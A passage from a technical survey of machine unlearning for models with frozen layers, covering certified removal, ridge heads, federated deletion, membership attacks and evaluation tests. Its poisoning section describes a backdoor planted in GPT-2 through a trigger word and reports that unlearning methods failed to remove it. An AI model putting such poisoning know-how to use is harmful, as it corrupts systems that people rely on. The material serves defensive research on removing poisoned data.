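The standard applied to head retraining so far is strict. Guo and colleagues call their definition "a very strong notion of removal" and accept that a weaker one may satisfy the person whose data it is. A developer who is correcting wrong labels has even less reason to care about traces in the weights, since the purpose is only to make the model give the right answers.

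Some guarantees cover only a model's behaviour. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, fit two simple statistical models, one to the full data and one to the retain set. They use the difference between the two models' predictions to estimate how deleting the data should change the classifier's answers, then add a scaled version of that difference to the classifier's output scores. The original network can stay unchanged. If the second simple model is the better match of the two for the ideal retrained classifier, the corrected outputs are provably no further from that classifier than the original outputs were. A developer can check only part of that condition in advance.

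Dine and Furon stress that their bounds are averages over inputs and do not protect individual examples. An average divergence of 0.01 over a thousand records could include a divergence of 10 on one of them. That may be acceptable for correcting labels, but in a deletion request that record could belong to the person who asked.

Two models can behave alike in one respect and differently in others. Goel and colleagues prove this by constructing two linear networks whose weights and test error are arbitrarily close, but which differ almost completely in robustness and fairness.

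Suppose two networks, A and B, each have 20 layers and 11 inputs. Every layer passes on the first ten values unchanged. The networks differ only in how the first layer treats the eleventh value, which it multiplies by 0 in A and by 0.001 in B. Each of the other 19 layers doubles that value. Both networks then add up their final values and answer "+" or "−" according to the sign of the sum. The eleventh input ends up with a weight of 0 in A and about 524 in B.

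In 99% of the data, the first ten inputs are all 1 (correct answer "+") or all −1 (correct answer "−"), and the eleventh is 0. In the other 1%, the minority group, the eleventh input has the opposite sign to the other inputs.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0% | 1% |
| Error on the minority group | 0% | 100% |
| Error when an attacker may change one input by 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

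Network B gets the whole minority group wrong because 10 − 524 is negative. An attacker can flip its answer on a majority example by moving the eleventh input from 0 to −0.1, which gives 10 − 52. (The printed theorem swaps the two networks in its line on robustness, but the proof has them this way round.)

Nobody trained these networks, and a real one is unlikely to double a single input 19 times. The theorem shows what can happen and is not a finding about head retraining, but the one weight that differs is in the first layer, which head retraining would leave unchanged. A developer could show that the frozen weights had hardly moved and that test error matched full retraining, and still not know whether the model was as fair or as robust as a retrained one. Goel and colleagues concluded that a test of unlearning should either measure such properties directly or plant a known flaw in the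 forget set and check whether unlearning removes it.

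## When the frozen layers never saw the deleted data

Head retraining falls short of full retraining only because the frozen layers learned from the forget set. If the forget set never influenced those layers, head retraining is equivalent to full retraining and is therefore exact unlearning. Developers who expect deletion requests can plan for this by using data that someone may later withdraw only to train the head.

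Fine-tuning the existing head benefits less from frozen layers that never saw the forget set, because the forget set still influenced the head's starting weights. Fine-tuning exactly matches full retraining only if training reaches the same final weights from any starting point, as it does for a one-layer head trained to convergence with a convex loss and weight decay.

### Backbones trained on other data

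Developers usually start with a backbone, a network that another organisation trained on a large, general collection of images or text. They freeze all of it and train a small head on users' data. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, describe this as the dominant pattern in healthcare, finance and legal services, where each institution trains its own head on sensitive records. If a hospital downloads a backbone and trains a head on 5,000 scans, and one patient then withdraws, it can train a new head on the other 4,999 and get the model it would have had without that patient.

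This works only for requests to delete the head's training data. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues took their features from a network trained on a billion Instagram images, which they treated as public data that nobody would ask to remove. But the fact that anyone can see a photograph doesn't settle whether its owner may withdraw it. Forgetting one of those Instagram photographs would require a new backbone trained without it. Guo and colleagues open their paper by asking what should happen to existing models when Flickr users ask for their photographs back.

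The same person can also appear in both collections. In one of their tests, Quan and colleagues train a head to classify the sentiment of tweets, using a backbone that was also trained on Twitter data. Someone who asks the head's developer to delete their tweets may have written others that were used to train the backbone. The developer often can't check, because whoever trained the backbone holds its training data. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that removing data from the head is not enough if the backbone was trained on data that people may revoke, and they leave that problem open.

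### Subtracting an example from a ridge head

With a frozen backbone, some heads can forget an example without any retraining. The simplest is ridge regression. Let fᵢ be the features of example i, yᵢ its label and γ the penalty on large weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ · w)² + γ‖w‖²

and the solution is

w = (S + γI)⁻¹ G, where S = Σ fᵢfᵢᵀ and G = Σ fᵢyᵢ

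S is a square table whose entry in row a and column b is feature a times feature b, summed over the examples. G is a list with one entry per feature. The data affect the weights only through S and G. Both are sums over the examples, so the developer can delete an example by subtracting its contribution from each and solving for the weights again.

Take three examples with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), labels 1, 0 and 1, and a penalty of 1. The sums are

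S = [2 1; 1 2] and G = (2, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows. Adding the penalty to the diagonal of S gives the equations 3w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, so the weights are (5/8, 1/8).

Now delete the third example. It contributed [1 1; 1 1] to S and (1, 1) to G. Subtracting these leaves

S = [1 0; 0 1] and G = (1, 0)

The equations become 2w₁ = 1 and 2w₂ = 0, so the weights are (1/2, 0). Training from scratch on the first two examples produces the same sums and therefore the same weights.

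The amount of computation for subtraction depends on the number of features, not the number of examples. Unlike head retraining, subtraction needs the deleted example's features but none of the remaining examples. A company could discard its raw training data after computing the sums, but it would have to keep each example's features or ask for the record again when someone requests its deletion.

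Even after exact removal, an attacker who can compare the old model with the new one may still be able to infer the deleted data. In the example, the weights changed by (1/8, 1/8), the same direction as the deleted features (1, 1). In general, multiplying the change in the weights by S + γI for the remaining data gives the deleted example's features times the old head's error on that example. Here the result is (1/4, 1/4), because the old head predicted 3/4 and the label was 1. Full retraining leaks just as much, since it produces the same new weights. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports almost perfect reconstruction of deleted examples from linear regression models, and good reconstruction from linear models on top of a network's features. It recommends differential privacy as a defence.

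### Ridge heads in federated learning

In federated learning, clients such as hospitals or phones keep their data and send a central server only summaries or model updates. Retraining is slow because it takes many rounds of communication. Quan and colleagues avoid this by using the two sums. Every client runs the same frozen backbone and sends its own S and G to the server, which adds them up and solves for the head. To delete data, a client sends that data's contribution to the sums, and the server subtracts it. The head doesn't depend on the order of the requests or on which client held which example.

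The server can solve the equations from scratch after each request or update the stored inverse of S + γI directly. The direct update takes less computation when a request covers only a few examples, but rounding errors can build up over many deletions. Quan and colleagues recommend solving from scratch whenever the update becomes numerically unstable.

They tested both versions with 100 clients on three image datasets and one of tweets, each with 768 features per example. The weights should match those of a ridge head trained centrally on all the data. On a dataset of handwritten characters, the relative difference was about one part in a billion when the server calculated in double precision. In single precision it was about 0.01% for the direct update and 0.5% for the fresh solution, so exactness depends in practice on the numerical precision used.

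The ridge heads were also more accurate, scoring 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.8% on the handwritten characters, against 97.4% and 76.2% for a linear head that the clients trained together by gradient descent. Quan and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to exactness, since the two kinds of head minimise different losses.

They also sent 200 requests to delete single examples. Each took one round of communication, and the total time was orders of magnitude below that of federated methods that sometimes retrain. When they deleted 20% of the data at once, a request took about 45 seconds. Computing the clients' sums took only about 6 of those seconds, and coordinating the clients took most of the rest.

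Quan and colleagues say that the sums do not expose individual raw examples but can leak information about the features and labels. When a request covers a single example, the server can recover that example's features and label. The client sends ffᵀ, which gives f up to its sign, and fyᵀ, which gives the sign and the label. In the three-example case above, the message [1 1; 1 1] and (1, 1) could only have come from features (1, 1) with label 1, assuming labels of 0 or 1. Quan and colleagues suggest adding up several clients' messages under encryption, but this hides the example only if other clients send changes in the same round.

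### Logistic heads and the leftover gradient

Most classifiers use a logistic loss, for which no pair of sums determines the solution. Guo and colleagues remove an example approximately, using one step of Newton's method, and prove that the error is too small to detect.

At the trained weights w*, the gradients from all the examples and the penalty add up to zero. Let Δ be the deleted example's share of that total. Without it, the gradient of the remaining loss is −Δ, so w* is no longer the minimum. Newton's method approximates the remaining loss by a quadratic bowl with the same slope and curvature at w*, and moves to the bottom of the bowl:

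w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. For ridge regression the loss is quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the retrained weights and gives the same result as subtracting from the sums. The curvature of the logistic loss changes with the weights, so the step lands near the minimum and leaves a small gradient.

The Hessian has one row and one column per weight. For a head with 2,000 weights, it has 4 million entries, which is easy to handle, but for a network with 10 million weights it would have 100 trillion. This is one reason to apply the method to a head. The other is that Guo and colleagues' proof requires a convex loss.

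If every feature vector has length at most 1, the leftover gradient for logistic regression has length at most

1 / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty per example. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.01. With λ = 0.0001 it is about 100, too loose to be of any use. Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second bound from the actual data, which was several orders of magnitude smaller in their tests.

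Even a tiny leftover gradient can reveal the deletion, because its direction depends on the deleted example. To hide it, Guo and colleagues draw a random noise vector b before training and add b · w to the loss, which tilts the loss slightly in a random direction. If removal leaves a gradient u, the resulting weights exactly minimize the loss with b − u in place of b. As long as u is small compared with the noise, someone who sees the weights but not b can't tell whether they came from imperfect removal with b or perfect retraining with b − u.

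The noise sets a budget. If each entry of b has standard deviation σ, the leftover gradients may add up to at most

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this is about 0.23σ. When the next deletion would push the total over the budget, the developer has to retrain the head with fresh noise. Stronger noise or a stronger penalty allows more deletions before retraining, but it lowers accuracy from the start, even if no one requests a deletion.

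The worst-case bound on the leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of examples removed if the developer removes them one at a time. It grows with the square of that number if the developer removes them all in one batch, because the method then computes the curvature only once. Removing ten examples separately therefore uses up to 10 times the budget of removing one, while removing them as a batch uses up to 100 times. When Guo and colleagues tested the method on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, the tighter data-based bound grew roughly in proportion to the number of removals in both cases. Oddly shaped digits required the largest updates, so deleting the data of people with unusual records is likely to use up the budget fastest.

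### What the certified update costs

Guo and colleagues tested the update on a million images from LSUN, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, using the Instagram-trained backbone. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a head that could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary head. One removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining the head took 124 seconds. On movie reviews, with features from the language model RoBERTa, a removal took 0.07 seconds and retraining took 61.5 seconds.

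These figures also favor plain head retraining, which is exact here, keeps the full 88.6% accuracy and takes about two minutes. If 10,000 requests each need an immediate response, the Newton update takes 80 minutes in total, while retraining after each one takes about two weeks. But a developer who is allowed to process the requests together can retrain once, in two minutes, with no noise and no budget. Data protection law rarely requires a response within seconds, so the certified update seems worth losing 5.3 points of accuracy only for heads that are much slower to train or for services that must delete at once.

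### Heads with as many weights as examples

The LSUN head had far more examples than weights, but many heads don't. For example, a clinic with 800 patients and a 768-feature backbone has about one example per weight. Two papers from 2025 study this case for heads with a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, and at first sight they disagree.

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that removing even a single example takes two Newton steps. An overlapping team, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), found in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that one step is enough, a difference that comes from the noise.

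Both add noise directly to the weights after the Newton steps. Zou and colleagues require a strict guarantee with δ = 0 and use Laplace noise, whose length grows in proportion to the number of weights, p. Pandey and colleagues use Gaussian noise, whose length grows only with √p. The results below are for one deletion, with p equal to n and constants and logarithms left out.

| Noise | Newton steps | Distance from retrained weights | Length of noise | Effect on a prediction |
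|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | 1/√n | √n/ε | 1/ε |
| Laplace | 2 | 1/n | 1/ε | 1/(ε√n) |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1/√n | 1/ε | 1/(ε√n) |

With one step and Laplace noise, the damage to predictions stays the same however much data the developer collects. A second step brings the weights so close to the retrained ones that much less noise is needed. Gaussian noise achieves the same reduction with only one step.

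The tradeoff is that Pandey and colleagues use a different guarantee. It requires that distinguishing an unlearned model from a retrained one be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean ε, both with standard deviation 1. At ε = 0.75, the value in most of their simulations, the best guesser is right at most 65% of the time. The usual definition with δ = 0 allows 68% at the same ε. Both papers also let the guarantee fail for a small fraction of datasets, because a bound that covers every possible dataset can be infinite.

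Pandey and colleagues checked the result on simulated logistic regression with equal numbers of examples and weights. As both numbers rose from 500 to 5,000, the prediction error after one step hardly changed with Laplace noise, but it fell by about two-thirds with Gaussian noise, as the theory predicts.

These guarantees cover only small numbers of deletions. Pandey and colleagues' result requires the number of deleted examples to grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, and Zou and colleagues' requires it to grow more slowly than the cube root. For a million examples, those roots are about 32 and 100. They describe growth rates, not exact limits, but both are far below the 10,000 removals on LSUN. Guo and colleagues had also used one Newton step and Gaussian noise, so the newer work mostly supports their method for small numbers of deletions and gives reason for caution about using it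 for more when the head has as many weights as examples.

### Private feature extractors

Sometimes no suitable backbone exists and the developer has to train the early layers on users' data. Guo and colleagues propose training them with differential privacy. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set T of possible models,

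Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] + δ

The inequality has the same form as the one in certified unlearning, but it applies to training itself, with no removal step. If it holds, the model hardly depends on any one example, so a developer who receives a deletion request can leave the model unchanged and still meet the definition of certified unlearning.

Differential privacy is stricter than unlearning requires. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and copies the label of the closest one, is not differentially private, yet deleting an example from its store removes that example's influence completely. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise during training, and Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy.

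Their Theorem 5 requires differentially private training only for the feature extractor. If the extractor is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private, and the head has a removal procedure that is (ε₂, δ₂)-certified for any fixed extractor, then the whole model is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified. The proof first holds the extractor fixed and shows that removing the example from the head changes the probability of each outcome by at most a factor of e^ε₂. Replacing the extractor with one trained without the example changes it by at most another factor of e^ε₁, and multiplying the two factors adds the exponents. Retraining the head is exact for a fixed extractor, so ε₂ and δ₂ are zero and the whole model is (ε₁, δ₁)-certified.

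That share grows with every deletion. An extractor that is private with parameter ε for one example is private with mε for a group of m, and δ grows somewhat faster than m. If ε is 0.1 for one deletion, it reaches 1 after 10 deletions and 5 after 50, when the guarantee is almost worthless. Retraining the head does not reset m, because the extractor was still trained on the full data. A private extractor therefore suits a service that expects a handful of deletions between full retrainings, but not one where thousands of people leave at once.

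Guo and colleagues combined a private feature extractor with a head trained for certified removal. They tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, using a small convolutional network, and divided the privacy budget so that the guarantee would cover 10 removals. At a total ε of about 0.1, the combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained privately from end to end. Each removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took more than 1.5 hours.

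Covering 10 removals at ε = 0.1 leaves an ε of about 0.01 per image, which is so strict that the extractor can hardly have learned anything from the photographs. Its features were probably close to those of an untrained network, with most of the learning happening in the head, which needed far less noise. The result is good evidence for choosing carefully where to add noise, but weaker evidence that private training can produce good features.

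### Random layers that never learn

If the extractor is never trained, its weights stay fixed at random values and cannot hold information about any data. *MUSO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) studies this case mathematically. Its model passes each input through one layer of random weights and trains only the output layer, which has more weights than there are training examples.

If the head already fits the retain set perfectly, fine-tuning on that set removes none of the forget set's influence. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the forget set in the training data and change its labels. They prove that with one choice of labels, fine-tuning ends at exactly the weights that retraining would reach from the original starting weights.

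The two-example head used earlier to show fine-tuning fail also shows how relabeling the deleted example can match retraining. Its original weights were (2, 3), and the deleted example had features (0, 1) and target 3. If the original training started from (0.4, −0.1), retraining from the same start gives (2, −0.1), which predicts −0.1 for the deleted example. If the developer relabels that example from 3 to −0.1 and fine-tunes on both examples, the weights also move to (2, −0.1).

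The correct label is always the retrained model's prediction. Yang and colleagues compute it without retraining. They take the weight change from the original training and keep only the part that lies in the span of the retained features. But adding that part to the starting weights already gives the retrained head, so in this setting the developer could skip the relabelling and fine-tuning. Either way, the developer must have saved the starting weights.

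Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 600 images of the digits 3 and 7 with 5,000 random features. After they deleted 200 randomly chosen images, the average squared difference from the retrained weights was 0.0485 before unlearning and 0.0002 after it. Giving the deleted images random wrong labels instead increased the difference to 0.0501. That model's accuracy on the deleted images was still within half a point of the retrained model's, so a test of that accuracy alone would not have shown that its weights had moved further from the retrained model's weights.

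The method is not exact in ordinary networks, because their features change during training. Yang and colleagues adapted it by recomputing the labels as training proceeds. On an 18-layer network and CIFAR-100, the adapted method came close to retraining for most whole-class deletions. But when they deleted a random 1% of the data, the membership attack score was 55.4 for the retrained model and 19.7 for theirs.

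### Frozen parts trained on a small sample

Frozen layers with random weights retain nothing about deleted data but produce poor features, while layers trained on all the data produce better features but can retain information about deleted examples. As a compromise, Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, train the frozen part of their system on a small random sample, typically at most 1% of the data. Deleting an example outside this sample leaves the frozen part unchanged, but deleting one from the sample requires rebuilding the whole system.

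Their system starts with features from a pretrained encoder, so the earlier caution about pretraining data applies here too. A base model trained on the sample makes a first prediction. The system also divides the feature space into bins and stores the number of examples in each bin and the sum of the base model's errors on them. To predict, it adds the average error in the relevant bins, scaled by a fixed factor, to the base model's answer. To delete an example, it subtracts the example's contribution from the counts and sums, much as with a ridge head. Tavory and colleagues prefer a ridge head when a linear model of modest size is accurate enough, and bins when the errors follow a more complicated pattern.

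Deleting only an example's label is different from deleting the whole example. A radiologist might retract a diagnosis while the hospital keeps the scan. For label deletion, the bins can be formed from the features of all the data, because their boundaries never depended on a label, and this makes them more precise. With 0.5% of the data in the sample, the label-only version came within two percentage points of sharded training, the standard exact method, on 11 of 15 datasets. Deleting the whole example requires bins based on the sample alone, which reduces accuracy more.

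At 0.5%, one deletion in 200 forces a rebuild. Tavory and colleagues keep several copies of the system, each with its own random sample, so that the others can go on working while one rebuilds. With three copies, the chance that a single deletion hits all three samples is about one in eight million. Large batches are another matter. If B people leave at once, the chance that all three copies need rebuilding is

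(1 − 0.995^B)³

The formula's result passes 1% at 49 deletions and 50% at 315. The paper puts the 1% point at 1,300 deletions, where the formula gives 99.6%. Head retraining on a pretrained backbone has no such threshold.

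## What tests on the model's outputs show

Frozen layers may keep information about the forget set that doesn't visibly affect the model's predictions. Class removal tests showed no effect from such information even when only one layer was retrained, so Goel and colleagues designed a deletion whose effect on the predictions would be easier to measure.

### The interclass confusion test

The test plants a flaw in the forget set by swapping labels between two classes. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, it goes as follows:

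1. Take 2,000 training pictures of cats and 2,000 of dogs, which is half of each class.
2. Swap their labels, so that these cats count as dogs and these dogs as cats.
3. Train the original model on all the data, including the mislabelled pictures.
4. Delete the 4,000 mislabelled pictures with the unlearning method under test.
5. Count how many of the 4,000 the model still assigns to the wrong one of the two classes. Do the same for 2,000 cats and dogs from the test set.

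The score, again called targeted error, is the share of pictures in which the model mistakes a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat. Mistaking a cat for a frog does not count, which keeps most unrelated mistakes out of the score. On the deleted pictures, the score shows what the model memorised about them, and on the test pictures it shows how far the wrong labels damaged its general ability to tell cats from dogs.

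The retain set has none of the swapped labels, so a model trained on it alone cannot learn the swap. Even a fully retrained model confuses some cats and dogs, because they look alike and a few of the dataset's own labels are wrong, so the baseline is that model's score rather than zero.

### Retraining 1, 10 or 50 layers

Goel and colleagues ran the test with their 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100 they swapped the labels of 200 maple images and 200 oak images, again half of each class. The percentages given here come from the exact counts they published for head fine-tuning with 10 and 50 layers.

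| Model | CIFAR-10, deleted images | CIFAR-10, new images | CIFAR-100, deleted images | CIFAR-100, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 46.4% | 98.8% | 35.0% |
| CF-10 | 30.7% | 16.8% | 81.3% | 28.5% |
| CF-50 | 14.2% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| Retrained | 9.8% | 9.2% | 16.0% | 15.5% |

The original model confused nearly half of the new cat and dog pictures, as expected with half the labels swapped. On the deleted pictures, CF-10 removed about two-thirds of the excess confusion for CIFAR-10 but only a fifth for CIFAR-100. CF-50 removed about 93% for both datasets.

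The retrained model confuses cats and dogs at almost the same rate in deleted and new pictures, since it was trained on neither. After CF-10 on CIFAR-10, the rates were 30.7% for deleted pictures and 16.8% for new ones, so someone who had the deleted pictures could detect from the predictions alone that the model still treated them differently. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. On CIFAR-10, CF-50 confused more cats and dogs than the retrained model did, yet its test error was slightly lower, at 9.25% compared with 9.33%.

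In Goel and colleagues' plots, the results for head retraining closely followed those for head fine-tuning at each k. Retraining only the last layer (EU-1) removed just a small fraction of the information about the forget set. The test could therefore distinguish EU-1 from full retraining, while the class removal test could not with the same number of deleted images.

A variant of the test, which gave random wrong labels to 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from all ten classes, provides exact figures for head retraining. The original model's test error was 14.3%. After deletion, it was 12.8% with EU-1, 12.0% with EU-10 and 10.4% with EU-50, compared with 8.8% for full retraining. With CF-1, CF-10 and CF-50, it was 13.0%, 12.0% and 10.0%. EU-50 retrained 50 layers, nearly half the network, but left more than a quarter of the error that full retraining removed.

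The frozen layers probably cause the remaining confusion in two ways. To fit the wrong labels, the original network had to give a mislabelled cat features like those of a dog. A new head trained on correctly labelled dogs then classifies that cat as a dog. The contradictory labels also weakened the training signal for learning the general differences between cats and dogs, and a new head cannot use differences that are missing from the features.

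The test works best with similar classes. Of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, models confused cats with dogs most and frogs with horses least. The test also becomes less informative as more of the final layers are retrained. In networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers, it still detected retained information when almost 30% of the layers had been retrained. With half the layers retrained, Goel and colleagues could not tell whether the information was gone or the test had stopped detecting it. They consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a method that claims to handle any deletion.

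### Training that makes later unlearning easier

Goel and colleagues tried two common ways of reducing how much a network memorises during training. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to the areas, so the network trains on fewer unmixed images. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every example. For this, they halved the number of passes through the training data in both the original training and the unlearning.

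Both techniques greatly reduced the original model's confusion on the mislabelled pictures but hardly changed its confusion on new ones. After unlearning, they reduced confusion on both sets of pictures. A model trained with both techniques and then unlearned with EU-10 did almost as well as an ordinary model unlearned with EU-50.

Using both techniques raised the original model's error on the unaffected CIFAR-10 classes from 6.5% to 8.0%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 32.5% to 30.0%. CutMix alone lowered the error on both datasets, to 5.8% and 27.3%. A developer who may have to delete data later therefore has good reason to use CutMix from the start, but this does not help with a model already trained without it.

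### Membership inference with a separate rule for each example

A membership attack that uses one confidence threshold for every image fails when some images are much easier than others. Suppose a model is 99% confident about an easy image whether or not the image was in its training data. On a hard image, it is 60% confident if it trained on the image and then unlearned it, and 30% confident if it never trained on it. A threshold of 80% always labels the easy image as a training example and the hard image as new, so it does no better than guessing on either. A separate threshold of 45% for the hard image would be right every time.

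Hayes and colleagues used an attack called U-LiRA, which makes a separate rule for each image:

1. Train many models on data that include the image and make each of them unlearn it. Train many others without the image.
2. Record each model's confidence p in the correct label, converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that unlearned the image and another to those that never saw it.
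4. Compute the log-odds for the model under attack and choose the group whose curve is higher at that value.

Suppose the curves are centred at 3 for "unlearned" and 1 for "never seen", both with a standard deviation of 1. A confidence of 95% gives log-odds of 2.94. The "unlearned" curve is about 6.6 times as high at that value, so the attacker puts the probability that the model once trained on the image at 87%.

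Hayes and colleagues trained 256 18-layer networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They applied every unlearning method to each network 40 times, each time to forget a different random selection of 200 dog pictures. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method, and they used half to fit the curves and half as targets.

Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and a simpler attack were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the simpler attack was right less than 55% of the time, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the simpler attack's. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the simpler attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for comparing methods even though it understates the risk that information is left.

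CF-k hardly changed U-LiRA's estimated probability of membership for most of the forgotten pictures. Hayes and colleagues compared the estimates before and after unlearning for all 5,000 dog pictures. They stress that the result applies to their choice of k and that other values may behave differently. They chose k to balance accuracy against forgetting and to match earlier experiments, and they unfroze only the last block of the network. Fine-tuning also lasted at most ten passes, so CF-k may have failed partly because the retrained layers barely changed.

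Hayes and colleagues show the attack's accuracy on EU-k in a chart but don't discuss it separately. U-LiRA beat the simpler attack by a wide margin on every method, including EU-k. They also note that many of the top entries in a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, were variations on EU-k and CF-k.

CF-k and several other unlearning methods also made a significant fraction of the retained dog pictures easier to identify as training data. In practice, this could reduce the privacy of people who had not asked for deletion. Further training on the retain set probably makes the model overfit those pictures. Hayes and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with differential privacy to prevent this.

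U-LiRA can also miss information when its bell curves fit badly. For one CIFAR-10 image, the attack was right 50.1% of the time, but replacing the bell curves with a more flexible fit raised this to 55.6%.

### Recognising altered copies of a deleted image

An unlearned model and a retrained one may agree about a deleted image but disagree about slightly altered copies of it. Hsu and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call residual knowledge:

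r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y]

Here m is the unlearned model, a is the retrained model, y is the image's correct label and x′ is a copy of the image with a small random change. If the unlearned model labels 90 of 100 such copies correctly and the retrained model labels 60 correctly, the ratio is 1.5. Hsu and colleagues average the ratio over the forget set and treat a value above 1 as a sign that the unlearned model has kept information.

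They tested this after deleting half of one CIFAR-10 class. In the same experiment, EU-k and CF-k were barely closer to the retrained model than the original model was. CF-k's ratio stayed high, close to the original model's. EU-k did better, and its pattern was more like that of their own method, which penalises the model for recognising altered copies. Some information still remained after EU-k, which they attribute to its frozen layers.

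A ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence, however, because the average ratio can exceed 1 even when two models are equally good overall. If one model recognises 90 of 100 copies of a first image and 60 of a second, and another model does the reverse, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08. Two models retrained from different random starts could differ in this way. A second retrained model would be a fairer baseline, but Hsu and colleagues compare every model with a single retrained model, whose own ratio is 1 by definition. The ratio is also undefined after class removal if the retrained model never predicts the deleted class, because the denominator is then zero.

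Simpler measurements from the same half-class experiment show the failure more clearly. On the retrained model, a membership attack classified 22.5% of the deleted images as unseen, compared with 0.9% on EU-k and 0.4% on CF-k. Hsu and colleagues also counted how many passes of fine-tuning each model needed to bring its loss on the forget set within 5% of the original model's. The retrained model needed about 17, EU-k about 4 and CF-k 1. This second test requires access to the weights because it trains the model further.

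Hsu and colleagues repeated the random-removal experiment on Small-CIFAR-5. They first trained both the original and the retrained model on the full CIFAR-10, which appears to include the deleted images, so the comparison is doubtful. When they altered the images with their strongest attack, both EU-k and CF-k had ratios near 1, which would otherwise suggest successful unlearning.

### Deliberately poisoned data

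An attacker can poison a training set by altering a few examples so that the trained model misbehaves. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested whether eight unlearning methods, including EU-k and CF-k, could undo the damage when the developer knows exactly which examples to delete. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computation of the original training, and none removed every kind of poison.

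One kind of attack is meant to lower accuracy on all images. The table gives the test accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 before unlearning and after ten passes of each method. The retrained model scored 89.2%.

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| EU-k | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| CF-k | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
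| Fine-tuning every layer | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Both head methods made the poisoned model less accurate, while fine-tuning every layer recovered most of the accuracy lost to the poison. The training settings probably explain much of EU-k's result, which weakens it as evidence against freezing layers. With 750 poisoned images, EU-k's accuracy rose from 29.3% after two passes to 49.9% after ten, and was still rising when training ended. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried learning rates only up to 0.00005, which is very low for training new layers from random weights. Hsu and colleagues used 0.01, and their EU-k model reached 93% test accuracy in ten passes, on data without poison.

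CF-k's result is harder to explain. The method starts from a trained head, and fine-tuning that head slowly on clean data should not lower its accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

Another attack leaves accuracy almost unchanged and serves mainly as a test of unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training images and recorded it. For each clean image, they computed how small changes to each pixel would affect the model's loss, and checked whether this pattern correlated with the recorded noise. If the noise left no trace in the model, the correlations average zero. The test needs only one training run, whereas U-LiRA needs hundreds of models, but computing the pattern normally requires access to the weights.

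On CIFAR-10, an ordinary membership attack found little sign of the deleted images after any of the eight methods, but the noise test showed that none of the methods had fully removed them. Head retraining (EU-k) did better on GPT-2, where it removed much of the noise's influence. Pawelczyk and colleagues had added a classification head to this 355-million-parameter language model and fine-tuned it on film reviews. One possible reason for the better result is that GPT-2's early layers had learned most of their features before the model was trained on the poisoned reviews.

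EU-k failed on the same language model when the model generated its answers as text instead of using a classification head. The poison in this test was a backdoor, in which the attacker altered reviews containing a trigger word so that the model would give a chosen answer whenever that word appeared. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that resetting the last layers badly damaged the model's ability to generate text. On CIFAR-10, they also tried poison that makes the model misclassify particular test images, and none of the methods they tested fully removed its effect.

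Experiments with linear models on a network's features suggest two explanations for these failures. Poisoned examples shift the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the shift takes more training. The shift is also nearly at right angles to the changes that training on clean data produces, so more clean training hardly reverses it. Ding and colleagues proved the same limit for fine-tuning in linear regression. Resetting the head avoids this limit in the head but not in the frozen layers.

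*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that tests unlearning methods on flipped labels and backdoors, found that their success varied significantly with the type of poison and the settings. A good score against one attack is therefore weak evidence that a method will work against another.

All of these tests assume that the developer has found every bad example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tests what happens when the developer finds and deletes only some of them. Even full retraining performed poorly against poisoning when the developer had identified 80% or less of the poisoned examples, including when poisoned examples made up only 1% of the training data. In the interclass confusion test, unlearning also worked only when the developer had found a large share of the mislabelled images. Head retraining would train its new layers on the same missed examples, and would keep frozen layers that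 had learned from all the bad examples.

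## What the frozen features still reveal

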